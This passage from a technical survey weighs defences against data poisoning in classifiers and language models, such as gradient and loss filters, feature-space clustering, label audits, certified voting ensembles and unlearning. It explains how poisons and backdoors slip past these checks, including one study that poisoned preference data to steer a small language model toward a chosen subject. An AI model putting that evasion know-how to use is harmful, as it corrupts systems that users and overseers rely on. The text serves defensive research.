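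SEVER looks for outliers among gradients instead. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss, $\bar g$ the average gradient, and $v$ the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This has the same weakness, because an example that the model already fits well has a small gradient. Once the model has learned the poisons, the clean members of the group have the larger gradients.

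Jagielski and colleagues tried both defences on four badly damaged clusters of faces, with a VGG-16 victim that trained only its last layer. The table shows the average target damage across the four, in percentage points:

| Poisoning rate | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 33 | 12 | 17.5 |

These averages combine very different results for individual clusters. At a rate of 2, TRIM lowered the damage to one cluster from 48 points to −2, so the model did slightly better on it than a clean model. On another cluster, the damage rose from 24 points to 26. Each cluster probably has about 40 test images, so a two-point rise is about one more misclassified image.

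In the results Jagielski and colleagues report, TRIM failed to reduce the damage in only three of the 12 tests and SEVER in only one, although they write that the damage stayed roughly the same or increased for many of these attacks. But they chose the clusters because the undefended model did badly on them, so some of the improvement would probably have appeared after any retraining.

TRIM also did better at a rate of 2 than at a rate of 1, which is surprising because the poisons should be harder to find once they are the majority. One possible reason is that a linear last layer can't easily treat these clusters separately from the faces around them. The poisons would then keep a high loss even when they outnumber the clean examples, which would be the first way the theorem can fail to apply.

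The results on film reviews were worse. At a rate of 2, TRIM didn't reduce the damage at all when the victim trained only BERT's last block, and reduced it by only about 8% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

### Searching feature space for odd subsets

Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to find backdoors. Activation clustering splits the examples that share a label into two clusters in the model's feature space and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures uses the same kind of score as SEVER, but computes it from features instead of gradients, and removes the examples that stand out most along the main direction of variation.

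A backdoor trigger can set poisons apart in feature space, but the poisons in a subpopulation attack are ordinary members of a natural group. A class such as "women" contains many natural groups, so splitting it into two clusters may separate older women from younger ones rather than poisoned examples from clean ones.

Jagielski and colleagues tested each defence on the worst-hit cluster in two datasets:

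| Victim | Defence | Poisons found | Training data removed | Target damage before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VGG-16 last layer, α = 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, VGG-16 last layer, α = 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews, fine-tuned BERT, α = 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Reviews, fine-tuned BERT, α = 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

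On face data, activation clustering deleted about 1,800 examples, including all of the roughly 40 poisons. Since no poisons were left, the remaining damage probably came from the loss of clean data, including members of the attacked group that lay close to the poisons. Accuracy outside the group also fell by 3.8 points.

On reviews, spectral signatures did no better than deleting 15% of the training data at random, which would have found about 15% of the poisons. The BERT victim's features changed during fine-tuning, while the features for the faces stayed fixed, so fine-tuning may have moved the poisoned reviews closer to clean reviews with the same label. Two clusters from different datasets can't establish this, but a later experiment on label audits, described below, also suggests it.

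### Closeness and duplicates

Another filter removes examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that an attacker can avoid this by putting the poisons close together, so that each has other poisons as near neighbours. A tight cluster can also get past a loss filter, because fitting many similar points lowers the total training loss more than fitting one isolated point.

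"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" proves that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker who has to get past a filter can do as much damage with copies of just two distinct points, one per class, as with any larger variety. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class. The paper's attacks added 3% poisoned data and raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. But the attacker knew the clean training data and wanted errors on all kinds of input, so the result doesn't show how well filters work against an attack on one group.

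Beta Poisoning combines several real examples of one class into each poison and labels it as another class. The poisons therefore form a tight cluster near the first class's average. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, use this closeness to detect them. One defence flags examples whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually small, and another flags examples too close to the average of the class they are not labelled as. Both found every poison with no false alarms on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

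The two results are compatible because one filter removes isolated points and the other removes crowded ones. A defender could use both, but neither is well suited to subpopulation attacks. Gulciftci and Gursoy used a poisoning rate of 20%, chose the thresholds that worked best, and by default averaged the distance over the nearest 10% of the dataset. In a training set of 25,000 images, that is 2,500 neighbours, far more than the roughly 181 poisons in a typical attack on a CIFAR-10 cluster.

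Poisons that are real photographs with flipped labels also create little extra crowding. At a poisoning rate of 1, the number of examples in the group's region doubles. If the examples are spread over ten dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks by only about 7%, since $2^{-1/10}\approx 0.93$.

Exact copies are much stronger evidence, and bootstrap sampling produces many of them. If the defender deletes them, only the distinct poisons remain, so a pool no larger than the group can never give a poisoning rate above 1. The table shows the average effect for a pool and a group of 50. The errors are predictions for the five-nearest-neighbour classifier from the earlier example, with the poisons mixed evenly into the group:

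| Rate before removal | Rate after removal | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 47% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 69% | 43% |

Removing duplicates takes almost no effort and eliminates more than a third of the predicted damage in each case. But an attacker can evade exact matching by changing one pixel in each copy. Looser matching would also delete genuine near-copies, such as successive frames of a video. In census data, two different people can have identical records, so even exact matches aren't always suspicious.

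### Checking each label against its surroundings

A neighbour check compares an example's label with the labels of similar examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, use the score

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)}\mathbb{1}(y_j\neq y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ examples closest to example $i$. A simple rule deletes every example whose label differs from the labels of more than half of its neighbours.

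The experiments used a backdoor attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of CIFAR-10's training labels but none of the images. They measured how often the check gave a random poison a higher score than a random clean example. When the attack made the model classify dogs with a trigger as cats, this happened 55% of the time using the poisoned model's own features, barely better than chance. It happened 97% of the time using features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 99.5% of the time using features from the same kind of network as the victim, trained on clean labels. The poisoned model's features worked poorly because the model had learned them from the wrong labels.

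A subpopulation attack creates a problem that changing the feature space can't solve. Dey and Islam note that flipped labels in the same region shield one another, and a subpopulation attacker puts all the poisons in one region. Suppose $k=20$ and each example's neighbours are a random mix of the group's poisons and clean members. The simple rule would then delete these shares of each:

| Poisoning rate | Poisons deleted | Clean members deleted |
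|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 4% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |

The rule removes nearly the whole attack at a rate of 0.5, but at a rate of 2 it leaves about 21 wrong labels for each right one. This is the same kind of failure as in the TRIM example.

Comparing each example with the average of a whole class may work better. Dey and Islam's prototype audit deletes an example if its features are much closer to another class's average than to its own. In a training set with 2,500 real trucks, about 181 poisons labeled "truck" would make up only 7% of the class, so they wouldn't move its average far. Even if the poisons outnumbered the clean cars in their group, they would usually look more like cars than trucks. The check isn't locally dependent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But it would also delete correctly labeled groups that don't look like the rest of their class.

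Against FLIP, the prototype audit deleted 6% of the training set and lowered the attack's success from 99.7% to 0.2% when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer. For dogs and cats, which look more alike, success fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. The audit had to delete 69 clean images to catch 90% of the truck poisons, compared with 8,630 for activation clustering and 11,145 for spectral signatures.

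These advantages shrank when the attacker knew about the audit. When an attacker chose flips to get past the prototype audit, that audit caught 1.4% of them and the neighbour check caught 58.5%. A subpopulation attacker could likewise choose a group that lies between two classes. Dey and Islam also warn that DINOv2 had already learned from many images like those in CIFAR-10, so it may be less useful for medical scans.

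*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) proposes a similar check for clean-label poisons. The check compares each example with its class average at many layers of a pre-trained network, not just the last. It is designed for attacks on a single input.

### Testing slices of trusted data

A defender can also look for the damage instead of the poisons by dividing a trusted test set into groups and measuring the model's accuracy on each, a method called slice validation. Jagielski and colleagues suggested doing this with a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but didn't test it.

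Suppose a defender checks a model on 100 slices of 50 labeled examples each, which takes 5,000 labels, and a clean model gets 10% of each slice wrong. Chance alone will produce a few slices with nine or ten errors. If the defender investigates only slices with at least 14 errors, the chance of any false alarm is about 3%. An attack that raises a slice's error rate by 61.6 percentage points would produce about 36 errors, so the defender would almost certainly notice it. An attack that raises the rate by 13 points would produce 11 or 12 errors on average, and the defender would miss it about three quarters of the time.

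This takes 5,000 trusted labels, and the slices have to match the attacked group fairly well. If the attacked cluster makes up a fifth of a slice, 61.6 points of damage to the cluster is only about 12 points across the slice. Slices based on age or race could therefore miss an attack on a cluster that doesn't follow those categories. The defender could also cluster the trusted data, preferably using a network that wasn't trained on the suspect labels.

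The labels must also come from a source the attacker can't reach, unlike the validation labels in the chest X-ray experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues.

### Voting among models trained on parts of the data

Certified defences offer a guarantee instead of a search. The defender splits the training data into $G$ separate parts, trains a classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. Adding one poison changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of poisons is below

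$$\frac{V_1-V_2}{2}$$

For example, if 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20 for "car", the attacker needs at least 30 poisons to change the result.

Another version of this defence, called bagging, trains each classifier on a bootstrap sample. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proved that bagging also gives a guarantee. The partition method uses a hash function to assign every example to exactly one part (*FCert*, 2024), whereas in bagging one poison can end up in several samples. If 100 classifiers each train on a sample of 1,000 drawn from 25,000 examples, each example appears in about four samples, so 13 poisons could reach more than half the classifiers.

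The hash function assigns each example to a part based on its contents, so identical copies always go to the same part. A hundred copies of one poison can therefore change only one vote, and only the number of distinct poisons matters to the guarantee.

A guarantee for one input doesn't directly show how much of a group the attacker can damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, therefore calculate the largest number of predictions that a single set of poisons can change at once. Suppose five classifiers vote on three photographs of cars, and each photograph gets three correct votes:

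| Photograph | Classifiers that vote correctly |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 |

One poison can change the result for any of these three photographs, so guarantees calculated separately for each photograph protect none of them. But no classifier votes correctly on all three, so a single poison can change at most two results. A joint guarantee can therefore promise that at least one photograph will still be classified correctly.

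A defender could calculate this for the members of a suspected group that are in the test set. The guarantee would cover only those inputs, not other members of the group, and the defender would have to know which group to check.

The bigger problem is the size of a typical attack. Chen, Li and colleagues show that no guarantee remains once the poisons can reach more than half of the classifiers. A guarantee against 181 poisons in different parts would therefore require splitting the 25,000-image CIFAR-10 training set into at least 362 parts of about 69 images each, or about seven per class. A typical attack on faces uses 38 poisons, so the defender would need 76 parts of about 92 faces each, which is more realistic with pre-trained features.

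Splitting the data may still help when the guarantee doesn't apply, but on average each part has the same ratio of poisons to clean examples as the full dataset. If 21 classifiers choose between two classes and each independently misclassifies 30% of a group, their majority vote will be wrong about 3% of the time. If each misclassifies 70% of the group, the vote will be wrong about 97% of the time. Voting therefore reduces the damage from a weak attack but increases the damage from a strong one. Making the parts very small could also prevent the classifiers from learning the group separately, which would help if the group resembles the rest of its class.

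*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives an example of protection beyond the guarantee. The researchers poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make a small language model produce content about a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. At the lower of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time on a single model, depending on the subject, but less than 2% of the time on an ensemble of 20. This wasn't a subpopulation attack, and voting should help when, as here, the attack succeeds on a single model less than half the time.

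Other recent work tries to get more protection from fewer parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand, instead of assuming that a single flipped label is enough to control it. When the classifiers were robust, splitting the data into a small number of parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it very finely. The method currently works for very wide networks and covers only label flips. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found the same conflict between guarantees and accuracy in networks that classify linked items. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data could usually be split into only about ten parts.

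### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies this to poisoned labels with a method called FLORAL. In each round, FLORAL finds the training examples that most influence a support vector machine's decision boundary, flips the labels of a random subset, and updates the model on the altered data.

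In one test, the labels of the most influential 40% of film reviews were flipped. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, ended with an accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 86.4% for FLORAL. But an ordinary support vector machine trained on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so most of the gain came from changing the classifier. Adversarial training made more difference on a small synthetic dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, where FLORAL ended at 76.8% and the ordinary support vector machine at 71.7%.

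Bal and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which hardly changes when a classifier fails on a small group. FLORAL also flips a random selection of influential labels rather than all the labels in one group, so it doesn't train the classifier against subpopulation attacks.

### Removing poisons after training

A defender who identifies the poisons after training can delete them and retrain the model. Unlearning is meant to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of availability attacks, targeted attacks and a new type of attack that adds random noise, even with a relatively large amount of computation.

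*MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results for flipped labels in CIFAR-10. Some methods balanced accuracy and removal fairly well, but one that coped with 2,500 poisoned examples lost accuracy with 5,000. The researchers assumed the defender had already identified the poisoned data. Neither study appears to include a subpopulation attack.

In practice, a defender may find only some of the poisons. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work showing that even full retraining then fails to remove a backdoor, because the remaining poisons reintroduce the trigger. The paper presents an unlearning method that starts from a partial list of poisons and has an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

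Finding some of the poisons should help more against a subpopulation attack, because the group's clean examples counteract the poisons that remain. But the benefit may appear only after many of them are removed. On the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models, a poisoning rate of 2 did barely more damage than a rate of 1, and about twice as much as a rate of 0.5. A defender facing the largest attack could therefore delete half the poisons and see almost no improvement after retraining. Deleting three quarters of them would cut the damage by about half.
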